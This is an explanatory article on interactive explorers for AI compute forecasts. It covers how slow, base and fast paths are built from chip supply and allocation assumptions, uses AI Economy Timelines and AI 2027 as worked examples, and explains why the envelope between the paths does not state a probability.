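# Scenario explorers for AI compute forecasts: how slow, base and fast paths are built, shown and read

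## What is a scenario explorer for compute forecasts?

A scenario explorer for compute forecasts is an interactive page that shows how much computing power, or "compute", artificial intelligence may use in the coming years under several sets of assumptions. Compute means the arithmetic that chips do to train an AI system and then to answer its users.

A scenario explorer usually opens with a chart. Time runs along the bottom, and three lines, with labels such as slow, base and fast, start from roughly today's level and spread apart. The vertical axis tends to be logarithmic, with each gridline worth ten times the one below it, because on an ordinary axis the early years would look flat. A table follows, with one row per scenario showing the value now, the value in 2030 or 2040, and the yearly growth rate. There is also a page listing the assumptions used as inputs, which cover what companies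 will spend on chips, how quickly chips will improve, how much electricity data centres can get, and what share of the total compute goes into a single AI model.

The band between the slow line and the fast line is the *envelope*. The middle line is the *base case*, which the builder uses as a reference. It need not be the median or the most likely path. Some builders cross two sets of assumptions, such as several levels of chip supply and several ways of dividing up the chips. The resulting table, called a *scenario matrix*, has one scenario in each cell.

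Forecasters study compute partly because training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better AI performance, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Some future compute can also be seen years ahead, because the facilities behind it take a long time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five, so some of the facilities that will supply compute in 2028 are already under construction. The spending is also large enough to matter outside the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

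### Units and quantities

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, commonly abbreviated FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

The *largest training run* is the compute used to train the biggest model of a given year. The largest one publicly known, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). A bigger run may well have happened, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The growth trend rests on more data. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At that pace it doubles every 5.2 months, according to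 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing power. The *H100-equivalent* (H100e) expresses every chip as a multiple of one reference chip, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.

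This measure relies on chips' published specifications, which can differ from their performance in use. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6×. A single company's growth rate also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about 2.2 times as much on compute in mid-2025 as a year earlier. OpenAI's data centres' electrical capacity roughly tripled over 2025, and its compute capacity in H100e quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These rates are consistent with each other because newer chips do more computing per dollar and per watt.

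*Total annual compute* is all the AI computing work that the world's chips can do in a year, for every purpose. The figures to hand describe a stock of chips rather than a year's work, so one has to convert. Epoch AI put the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Some 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. To show how chips turn into FLOP, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and achieves 30% of that in practice. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, which gives

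16×10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 × 3.15×10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.5×10²⁹ FLOP a year.

This estimate is rough. Counting 8-bit operations, as the H100e does, would about double it, and 30% is a guess when applied to every AI chip in the world. But the order of magnitude is good enough to show that training Grok 4 took roughly one three-hundredth of what the chips running at the end of 2025 could do in a year.

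The total stock of computing power grows more slowly than the largest run. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. These sales add to the stock, which about tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate. Adding the projected 2026 sales to the existing stock gives growth of about 2.7× for that year.

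*Effective compute* is raw compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, every FLOP counts double. Nobody can measure this factor directly, but prices offer a hint. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Better chips explain little of that, since chip performance per dollar has grown only 1.49× a year since 2023. The rest, at least a factor of six, is some mixture of better algorithms, smaller models and perhaps thinner profit margins. These prices are also for running models rather than training them, so they are only a rough guide. An explorer that plots effective compute depends heavily on a very uncertain multiplier, so it helps to check whether the axis shows raw or effective compute.

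### Why the growth of training runs is not the growth of the total

The most common reading mistake, according to the documentation of *AI Economy Timelines*, an explorer of frontier AI compute, is to confuse the growth of training runs with the growth of total annual compute. Training-run compute grows 5× a year, while total annual compute grows about 3×. A reader who applies the 5× rate to the total overestimates it by a factor of 1.7 after one year and (5/3)⁵, or about 13, after five.

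Both growth rates can hold at once because a training run can take a larger share of the total, but that share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. The figures below set the world's starting stock at 100.

| Year | World total | The two companies | Their share |
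|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% |

The last row cannot happen, because at some point in the sixth year the two companies would be using every AI chip on Earth. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that to sustain growth of 4× a year from there, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

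The practical headroom for a single training run is much smaller than the world's total compute implies, because the run gets only a share of its developer's compute and the developer has only a share of the world's. If runs grow 5× a year and the world total grows 3×, a run starting from Grok 4's one three-hundredth of the total would take about eleven years to use all of it. But OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held, all the final runs of one of the world's best-equipped developers used less than 4% of the world's compute.

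Working from mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI thought that developers might keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if their total stock grew more slowly. Developers can also train for longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

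### Scenario, projection, forecast and interval

People use several words for statements about the future interchangeably, and OpenAI's compute can illustrate how they differ. A *scenario* is one set of assumptions together with the path that follows from them. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, a stock that was growing about 2.2× a year. One scenario assumes that the stock keeps growing at that rate. A scenario carries no probability unless somebody states one.

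Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold rise, which takes a little over five years at 2.2× a year, so the scenario reaches a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. That date is a *conditional projection*, meaning the result the model gives if its assumptions hold. A reader can accept the arithmetic and still think the assumptions are very unlikely to hold.

Epoch AI did doubt it. Its own *forecast*, meaning what it expected to happen, was around 2035, because it estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between planning a project and having it in use. It called this a best guess and said the delay might be smaller. The same data therefore led to two dates five years apart, and a reader who quoted 2030 as Epoch AI's prediction would have been wrong.

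Neither date comes with a probability, but a *probability interval* does. For example, Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. This means Epoch AI gives the true figure a 90% chance of lying between those bounds, and that probability is the interval's *coverage*. The slow and fast lines on a chart look much like the edges of such an interval, although the builder may never have attached a percentage to them.

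### Three kinds of explorer

Some explorers are read-only viewers. The builder has already run the model, and the user picks a scenario and views the results but cannot change the inputs. *AI Economy Timelines* is one example.

A *sandbox* lets the user change the inputs and recalculates the results. *Interactive Visualization*, a small personal project that draws on Epoch AI's chip data, is a simple example. Its results panel shows 480 million H100e in five years, 32 times the starting level, with a power demand of 336 gigawatts and a cost of $12 trillion. The panel also lists growth of 3.3× a year, which would compound to almost 400 times over five years, so the two growth figures cannot belong to the same path. Sandboxes often come with *presets*, ready-made sets of values that a user can load and change.

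Simulators produce distributions instead of single lines. The builder gives each uncertain input a range of values, and the program draws from those ranges at random many times and reports the spread of the results. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, uses this technique, called the Monte Carlo method. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses it to estimate who owns which chips today, with the median of the draws as the headline figure and an interval from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch AI calls that page an explorer too, but it contains no scenarios of the future.

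With any of the three, a user can do an *assumption audit*, which means listing the inputs and checking each one's source, how much confidence it deserves and how much it affects the result. In a sandbox the user can run these checks directly, but in a read-only viewer the checks depend on what the builder has published.

### Downstream users

A *downstream user* is anyone who uses an explorer's output to make a decision or as an input to another model. A regulator who writes a compute threshold into a rule wants to know how many models will cross it, and Epoch AI has projected that count through 2030 in median, "conservative" and "aggressive" versions. Power planners have to find the electricity for AI compute, which already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Economists include compute in models of investment and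 growth such as GATE.

Other forecasters use compute to estimate what AI will be able to do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, calculates the compute needed to run AI research agents. It projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later counted roughly 20 million sold, so the compute projection was close for its first year. The link from compute to capable research agents needs separate evidence, because chip counts don't measure what AI can do.

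## How are the slow, base and fast paths built?

One common method is to estimate how much computing all the world's AI chips could do in each future year, then decide what share of it goes to the use shown in the chart, such as the largest training run. A slow path combines low supply with a small share, and a fast path combines high supply with a large share.

*AI Economy Timelines*, a small open-source project, is a convenient example because it publishes every step of this construction. Its May 2026 memos list an "automated analysis pipeline" as their author. The project's figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating future compute. For 2025, even the slow path in its *Allocation Layer* (2026) has a largest run about five times the size of Grok 4.

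### Supply: the tightest limit

For each year from 2024 to 2040, the model calculates how many H100-equivalents the world could run under each of four limits. The chip limit adds up shipments and subtracts chips that retire after five or six years. The capital limit is the number of chips that the money spent so far could have bought. The power limit divides the electricity available for AI by the power each chip draws, including its share of server and cooling power. The data-centre limit uses the same electricity but counts only the part available at sites that can host chips, because a site may have a grid connection but lack transformers, cooling or permits.

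The smallest of these numbers is the stock of chips for that year. The formula in AI Economy Timelines' *Project Scope* then comes down to

total annual compute = smallest stock × peak speed of an H100 × seconds in a year × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

In the base case, the stock grows from 3.18 million H100e in 2024 to 959 million in 2040, about 300-fold. Total annual compute grows 416-fold, from 3.97×10²⁸ to 1.65×10³¹ FLOP. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from utilisation, which must rise from about 40% to 55% to match these figures.

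When a forecast sets compute at the smallest of several limits, extra supply of one input often adds little. AI Economy Timelines' *Supply Capacity Model* (2026) tests this by changing one input at a time in the base case. Doubling the available capital raises compute in 2040 by only about 40%, because chips soon become the tightest limit. Doubling data-centre power capacity changes nothing, because the base case already has more power than it needs.

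The builder made four supply cases by loosening or tightening the inputs.

| Supply case | Tightest limit | Total in 2024 (FLOP) | Total in 2040 (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Capital until 2036, then chips | 3.97×10²⁸ | 1.65×10³¹ | 416× |
| Capital-rich | Mostly chips, but capital from 2028 to 2034 | 4.37×10²⁸ | 2.89×10³¹ | 661× |
| Chip-constrained | Capital until 2026, then chips | 3.83×10²⁸ | 6.54×10³⁰ | 171× |
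| Power and data centres | Capital until 2026, then data centres | 3.50×10²⁸ | 6.64×10³⁰ | 190× |

The case names can mislead. The power and data-centre case is limited by data-centre construction, which a power planner could mistake for an electricity shortage. By 2040, only 65% of the nominal data-centre capacity in this case can host AI chips. Electricity itself is never the tightest limit in any of the four cases, because the model assumes that chips become much more energy-efficient.

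The base case also requires a steep rise in yearly capital spending, from $210 billion in 2024 to $3 trillion in 2040, or about $22 trillion over the whole period. "Base" here means that spending keeps growing at a pace the builder considers central, which a reader may well find optimistic.

### Allocation: one run's share

The allocation layer divides the total among six uses: inference, training, experiments for AI research, post-training (further training that turns a raw model into a usable one), safety testing, and reserved or idle capacity. In the base case for 2024, inference gets 55% and training 30%.

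Three more fractions narrow the training compute down to a single run: the share that belongs to the leading developers, the share of those developers' training compute that goes into the largest run, and a discount for chips in separate clusters that can't all work on the same job. For 2024, the base case gives 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0351, so the largest run takes 3.5% of the world's AI compute.

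There are three scenarios besides the base case. In the inference-heavy scenario, serving users takes most of the compute. In the research scenario, experiments get more of it. The third scenario is a training race.

| Allocation case | Training | Leading developers | Largest run | Cluster discount | Run's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2024 | 30% | 65% | 20% | 90% | 3.51% |
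| Base, 2030 | 24% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 1.30% |
| Base, 2040 | 18% | 55% | 5% | 85% | 0.42% |
| Inference-heavy, 2040 | 10% | 50% | 3% | 80% | 0.12% |
| Research, 2040 | 18% | 55% | 7% | 80% | 0.55% |
| Training race, 2040 | 35% | 65% | 15% | 95% | 3.24% |

The largest run grows much less than the total because its share of the total shrinks. In the base case, the total grows 416-fold while the run's share falls to about an eighth of its starting value, so the run grows about 50-fold, from 1.39×10²⁷ to 6.93×10²⁸ FLOP. A factor of four in that fall comes from one column, the largest run's share of the leading developers' training compute, which drops from 20% to 5%. Those developers' training compute therefore goes from the equivalent of five such runs a year to twenty.

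AI Economy Timelines assumes that a single training run's share of total compute will fall, and its builder entered the falling shares by hand, without an outside source. It presents the decline as its central finding about allocation, on the grounds that total compute grows faster than any single run can absorb, but the model doesn't calculate how much a run can absorb. If the share had stayed at 3.5%, the base case would reach 5.8×10²⁹ FLOP in 2040, over eight times the published figure. The share has probably been rising, since training runs have lately grown faster than the world's total compute.

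### From sixteen cells to three lines

The scenario matrix has 16 cells, one for each combination of four supply cases and four allocation cases. The table gives the size of the largest training run of 2040, in units of 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Supply case | Inference-heavy | Base | Research | Training race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-constrained | 0.78 (slow) | 2.75 | 3.62 | 21.2 |
| Power and data centres | 0.80 | 2.79 | 3.68 | 21.5 |
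| Base | 1.98 | 6.93 (base) | 9.13 | 53.4 |
| Capital-rich | 3.47 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 93.8 (fast) |

Every cell in the matrix is a supply total multiplied by an allocation share, so the 16 results for a given year come from only eight separate numbers. The shares don't change with supply, although in reality they might. AI Economy Timelines mentions that a chip shortage could force developers to concentrate their chips, because very large runs would otherwise be infeasible. That would raise the share in the cells where the total is lowest, and so raise the slow path. Each cell also keeps one supply case for all 17 years, so the matrix can't represent a chip shortage that ends in 2029 and is followed by a shortage of data centres.

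In 2040 the fast path is about 120 times the slow path (the project's own documents say roughly 50, which doesn't match their table). Supply accounts for a factor of 4.4, which is 2.89×10³¹ divided by 6.54×10³⁰. Allocation accounts for a factor of 27, which breaks down further into

3.5 (training) × 1.3 (leading developers) × 5 (largest run) × 1.19 (cluster discount) ≈ 27.

The assumption about how much of the leading developers' training compute goes into the largest run widens the range between the slow and fast paths more than all the supply-side assumptions combined.

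AI Economy Timelines concludes from results like these that how people use compute matters more to the largest run than how much compute exists. That is true in the model, but the result depends on how wide a range the builder chose for each set of cases. In 2030, the largest run on the fast path is 22 times the size of the one on the slow path, and supply contributes a factor of about 3 and allocation about 7. Yet Epoch AI's range for the chips available for training in 2030, which the project cites, runs from 20 million to 400 million H100e, a factor of 20. If the supply cases had spanned that whole range, supply would have mattered more than allocation in 2030.

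The growth rates that the project lists beside the paths are averages over 16 years, at 14.1% a year for slow, 27.6% for base and 48.1% for fast. In the base case, the run grows about 61% a year until 2030 and only 11% a year afterwards. A reader who applied 27.6% from the start would put the 2030 run at 6×10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the model's figure. The slow path rises by just 13% in the ten years after 2030.

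Some of the bending comes from interpolation. The builder set the allocation shares only for 2024, 2030 and 2040, and the supply inputs for those years plus 2025 and 2026. The model draws straight lines between these points. An input that rises by the same amount every year grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the straight lines cause part of the slowdown between two points.

### The pages and the handoff table

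The explorer has nine pages, which the user views in a browser. It opens with an overview of the model, followed by the matrix, which the user can sort and filter. The supply page has charts of compute, chip stock and required capital, and a coloured grid that shows which limit is tightest each year. On the allocation page, the user picks one supply case and one allocation case and sees how the compute is divided among the six uses over time.

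The presets on the page for the largest training run only control which precomputed lines appear on the chart. One preset shows slow, base and fast, and another shows all 16 lines. To change an assumption, a user has to edit the input files and run the model again, according to AI Economy Timelines' *Streamlit Demo Guide*. The same page can overlay the historical trend of about 6× growth a year. The trend line starts at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, far below all three paths, and by 2030 it is about three times higher than the fast one. Three other pages list the assumptions, their sources and the date of the last run.

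The sixth page is the one for downstream users. It contains the handoff table, a wide table with one row per year that anyone can download and feed into another model. The project also offers it as a spreadsheet, in which, according to AI Economy Timelines' *Review Workbook Guide*, the slow column is red, the base column yellow and the fast column green. These are some of its entries, in FLOP:

| Year | Largest run, slow | Largest run, base | Largest run, fast | All training, base | All inference, base |
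|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.52×10²⁶ | 1.39×10²⁷ | 1.74×10²⁷ | 1.19×10²⁸ | 2.18×10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 6.91×10²⁷ | 2.39×10²⁸ | 1.53×10²⁹ | 4.42×10²⁹ | 1.10×10³⁰ |
| 2040 | 7.84×10²⁷ | 6.93×10²⁸ | 9.38×10²⁹ | 2.96×10³⁰ | 1.07×10³¹ |

The project designed the table for its next layer, which will convert raw compute into effective compute. It had not yet built that layer in May 2026. AI Economy Timelines' *Model State* (2026) quotes a central estimate of about 3× a year for the gain from better algorithms, which would compound to a factor of 43 million by 2040. At 1.5× a year, the low end of the range it quotes, the factor would be about 660. These two factors differ about 65,000-fold, far more than the 120-fold gap between the slow and fast paths.

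Passing three columns to a downstream model instead of sixteen makes the results easier to explain. A model that carried every cell would produce sixteen results, many of them close together. For instance, the two bottleneck rows are nearly identical by 2040. But the shorter table leaves out information some users need.

The slow and fast columns show the extremes of the *largest run*, but not necessarily of other quantities, such as the compute used to serve users (inference). The handoff page gives inference totals only for the base case, but readers can calculate the others from the shares. In 2040, inference comes to 5.1×10³⁰ FLOP in the slow cell and 1.3×10³¹ in the fast one, a 2.5-fold gap. The lowest inference total comes from scarce chips combined with a training race, and the highest, almost eight times as large, comes from rich capital combined with inference-heavy allocation. A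 planner who scaled demand for AI services by the 120-fold gap in the largest run would therefore greatly overestimate the range, and one who used the slow and fast cells as bounds would underestimate it.

The mixed cells disappear too, and they can be more instructive. With scarce chips and a training race, the largest run of 2040 is three times the base case, although the world has only 40% as much compute. The largest run is half the base case with rich capital and inference-heavy allocation, despite 75% more compute worldwide. A regulator who watches only total compute would misjudge the largest run in both cases. The allocation memo recommended two further cells as stress tests, including base supply with inference-heavy allocation, but they have no column in the handoff table.

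The table also has no column for the tightest limit. AI Economy Timelines' *Output Guide* explains that a later model would need one because compute responds very differently to a change when chips are scarce than when money is. An economist testing a subsidy for data centres would get no extra compute in a year when chips are the tightest limit, but couldn't see that from the three columns.

The slow column is not always the lowest. In the published matrix, combining power and data-centre limits with inference-heavy allocation gives a smaller run than the slow column does, by 9% in 2024 and 19% in 2030. The order for 2030 depends on which of the project's memos one uses, because their supply totals disagree. The builder chose the slow cell by its value in 2040, and users see that same cell when they look at 2030.

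### One path with ranges

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, uses the same two steps but draws a single path. For supply, it multiplies a 1.35× annual gain in chip efficiency by 1.65× annual growth in chip production, which gives growth of about 2.25× a year. The production figure starts from a projection that capacity for high-bandwidth memory and for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, will double each year. That doubling is then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

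To estimate allocation, the forecast multiplied the world's chips by the leading company's share and by the fraction of that share used for training. Agent-1, a fictional model in the scenario, trains from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has about 18 million H100e. The leading company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its compute for training, or about 650,000 H100e. Running these for eight months at 30% of peak speed gives roughly 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which matches the forecast's figure.

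The same calculation gives each of the five fictional runs' share of the world's compute. The share rises from 2.4% to 5%, then falls to 3.6% by the end of 2027. In the base case of *AI Economy Timelines*, it falls from the first year. The two builders made opposite assumptions about the near future. Neither had much public data on how companies divide their compute, so readers have little reason to treat either assumption as settled.

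The AI 2027 forecast shows uncertainty through ranges for some inputs and grades for its sections, instead of slow and fast paths. For example, it gives each of the two or three largest developers 15% to 20% of global compute by the end of 2027. It grades the sections on chip production and chip ownership as "uncertain but informed", and the section on how a company uses its compute as a best guess that depends heavily on the scenario's story of rapid AI progress. The grades show readers which half of the calculation is weaker, but someone who copies only the figure of 4×10²⁷ FLOP into another model loses that information and has no lower figure to try alongside it.

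### One total, divided by region

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the AI 2027 forecast but varies only how compute is allocated. It also has a single path for the world, with data-centre capacity rising from about 30 GW to about 370 GW by 2031. That is slower than the AI 2027 team's 2025 estimate of 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 projects that annual growth will fall from 2.2× to 1.25×, mainly because the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce.

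Its builders checked the 370 GW total against the supply of those machines. They assumed the world would have around 700 by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, it would yield 390 to 430 GW. The total is therefore within the physical limit, but that doesn't mean anyone will build that much.

Two versions of the future then divide the same world total of AI compute. The builders argue that the total stays fixed because chip makers already produce close to the maximum, so a European data centre only changes where the chips go. In the default version, Europe has a little over 5% of the total in 2031, or about 21 GW. In the story's epilogue, where Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy, it has 15%, or about 56 GW. Most of the difference comes out of the American share, which falls by around nine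 percentage points.

This design isolates the effect of European policy, the scenario's subject. It is less useful to a grid operator who wants to know what happens if the global build-out falls short. The European figure comes from a database of announced data centres and the world figure from chip supply, so one can change without the other. If Europe completed its 21 GW while the world reached only 250 GW, Europe's share would be over 8% without any change in policy.

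A region's share of compute also depends on the unit. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less computation per watt. The builders use gigawatts because policymakers use them to plan electricity grids, and because Europe and the United States run the same hardware. A comparison with China would require converting the regional shares to H100-equivalents.

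### Stories first, numbers afterwards

A scenario matrix can also begin with events. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, organised *The future of AI* around two questions: whether AI that automates research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether a single developer dominates or several compete. The resulting five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. The second question concerns concentration among developers, whereas in *AI Economy Timelines* concentration means how much compute goes into one run.

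These two questions simplify a larger exercise. The Centre for Future Generations says it started with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Each factor is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It then changed some of the stories after feedback from 20 outside experts.

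The team chose those scenarios largely for their relevance. It dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and effective guardrails against misuse because misuse was a more useful case for policymakers to think about. The team said explicitly that it did not drop the combination for being unlikely. It also considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. The number of bad endings among the ten is therefore a poor guide to how likely a bad outcome is.

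The team wrote the stories first and then added compute figures. It took Grok 3, at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest run of 2024 and gave each scenario a starting growth rate, from 2.5× a year in Plateau to 3.5× in Take-off. Growth slows over time in every scenario, most sharply in Plateau. Without any slowdown, the largest runs in Plateau and Take-off would differ about five-fold after five years. The team then adjusted the curves to fit the stories. An AI accident in 2028 slows training in Diplomacy, and an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the chip supply in one ending of Arms Race.

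An explorer built this way can show how the same amount of compute can lead to different outcomes. In Plateau, a fictional company starts a training run in 2027 with five times the compute of any public model so far. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and investors leave. In the other, the same run produces a reliable agent, a rival releases a comparable open model, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. Compute is the same in both futures up to that point, so a downstream user who had only the compute curve could not tell which one was coming.

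## Does the gap between slow and fast state a probability?

The outcome has some probability of falling between the slow and fast paths, but a reader can't get it from the chart. That probability depends on how extreme the builder made each input, whether the inputs tend to move together, and what the builder left out.

Compute in 2040 could take any value on a continuous scale, so the chance that it lands exactly on the slow path is zero. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values of Key Social, Economic and Resource Variables* (2013), from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, a research centre based at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that only a range of values can have a useful probability. The 2040 figure therefore has some probability of falling between the slow and fast paths, but AI Economy Timelines does not state it. In May 2026, its list of unbuilt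 parts still included projections with "confidence bands rather than scenario point estimates".

### What happens when extremes multiply

Suppose the largest training run equals the world's total compute, S, multiplied by the run's share of it, A. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(run) = ln S + ln A.

Suppose also that the logarithm of each factor follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. The builder sets both factors at their 10th percentiles for the slow path and at their 90th percentiles for the fast path. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the slow path lies 2 × 1.28σ = 2.56σ below the median of ln(run).

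How unlikely that is depends on the spread of the sum, which in turn depends on the correlation ρ between the factors:

standard deviation of ln(run) = σ√(2 + 2ρ).

If the factors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 1.41σ. The slow path then lies 2.56/1.41 = 1.81 standard deviations below the median, at about the 3.5th percentile, and the fast path lies at about the 96.5th. The envelope therefore covers about 93% of the probability, although the builder used an 80% range for each factor.

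The slow corner lies at the 3.5th percentile. The chance that both factors fall below their 10th percentiles is 1% (10% of 10%). The other 2.5% comes from runs that end up just as small because one factor is only a little low and the other is extremely low.

The same formula gives the other cases.

| Factors at their extremes | Correlation | Percentile of the slow path | Coverage of the envelope |
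|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 10th | 80% |
| Two | 0.5 | 7th | 86% |
| Two | 0 | 3.5th | 93% |
| Two | −0.5 | 0.5th | 99% |
| Three | 0 | 1.3th | 97% |
| Four | 0 | 0.5th | 99% |

The envelope keeps the 80% coverage of its inputs only if the factors have a perfect positive correlation. For compute, the correlation could be positive if enthusiastic investors pay for both more chips and bigger training runs, or negative if a chip shortage forces developers to concentrate the chips they have.

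If two factors each have a 10th percentile of a third of their median and a 90th percentile of three times their median, combining the extremes puts the slow path at a ninth of the base case and the fast path at nine times the base case, an 81-fold gap. If the factors are independent, the band that covers 80% runs from 1/4.7 to 4.7 times the median, a 22-fold gap. Combining the extremes therefore makes an intended 80% band almost four times too wide.

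Builders can also pair an extreme value of one factor with the middle value of another. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, lists this among the basic choices in designing scenarios. In the two-factor example, moving one factor and leaving the other at its median puts the slow path at the 18th percentile, and the envelope covers only about 64% of the probability.

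The number of factors depends partly on how the builder groups them. In AI Economy Timelines, the supply cases behind the slow and fast paths differ 4.4-fold in 2040 and the allocation cases 27-fold. The builder never described these as 10th and 90th percentiles. If they were, and if supply and allocation were independent, the slow and fast paths would enclose 91% of outcomes. But the 27-fold range is the product of four smaller ranges. If the percentiles applied instead to supply and each of those four, and all five factors were independent, the same two paths would enclose 98%.

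Coverage also applies to a particular date. If a band has a 93% chance of containing the outcome in 2030 and a 93% chance in 2040, the chance that it contains both is between 86% and 93%. The chance that the whole path stays inside the band every year may be lower still.

### What no scenario varies

Factors that have the same value in every scenario cause the opposite error, making the envelope narrower than it looks. If a third factor with the same spread is added to the two independent ones but kept fixed in both the slow and fast paths, the edges of the envelope stay 2.56σ from the middle. The standard deviation of the outcome, however, rises from 1.41σ to √3σ, or 1.73σ, so coverage falls from 93% to 86%. Coverage falls to 70% if the fixed factor has twice the spread of each of the others, and to 56% if it has three times the spread.

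This problem can arise when a reader converts raw compute into effective compute. Multiplying all three paths of AI Economy Timelines by the same gain from better algorithms treats that gain as certain and leaves the 120-fold gap in 2040 unchanged. But the central and low estimates of the gain differ about 65,000-fold by then. If the central estimate is the median, the low one is the 10th percentile, and the logarithm of the gain is also normal, the band that covered 91% of outcomes for raw compute would cover only about 20% for effective compute. This calculation uses 10th and 90th percentiles for supply and allocation, as before.

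The ranges for the factors that *do* vary may also be too narrow. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making summarises laboratory studies in which people gave probability distributions for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should have fallen in the middle half of the distribution 50% of the time, but it typically fell there only 20% to 40% of the time. If 30% is representative, the true spread is about 1.75 times the stated one, which would cut the coverage of the two-factor envelope from 93% to 70%.

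Those were mostly trivia questions. A specialist in chip supply may do better, though the record of energy forecasting is not encouraging. The Center reviewed forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that analysts made between 1960 and 1980. Even the ones with fairly wide uncertainty bands missed the actual value.

A builder can widen a range after reading such studies, but can't do much about a factor nobody has thought of. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes omissions due to lack of knowledge as impossible, in principle, to quantify. The coverage in the table is therefore right only if no other factor matters. Combining extremes widens the band and leaving factors out makes it too narrow, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

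### Counting scenarios

In 12 of the 16 cells of AI Economy Timelines' matrix, the largest training run of 2040 stays below 2×10²⁹ FLOP. That doesn't make the probability 75%, because the share depends on how many cases of each kind the builder wrote. The four cells above that level are the four with a training race, and the builder wrote three allocation cases without a race and one with. If the builder added a second, similar race case, nothing in the world would change, but the matrix would have 20 cells and the share below that level would drop to 60%.

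The matrix gives a probability only if each case is assigned one. If the four allocation cases were the only possibilities, the same 12 cells would add up to 90% with a 10% chance of the training race, and to 50% with an even chance.

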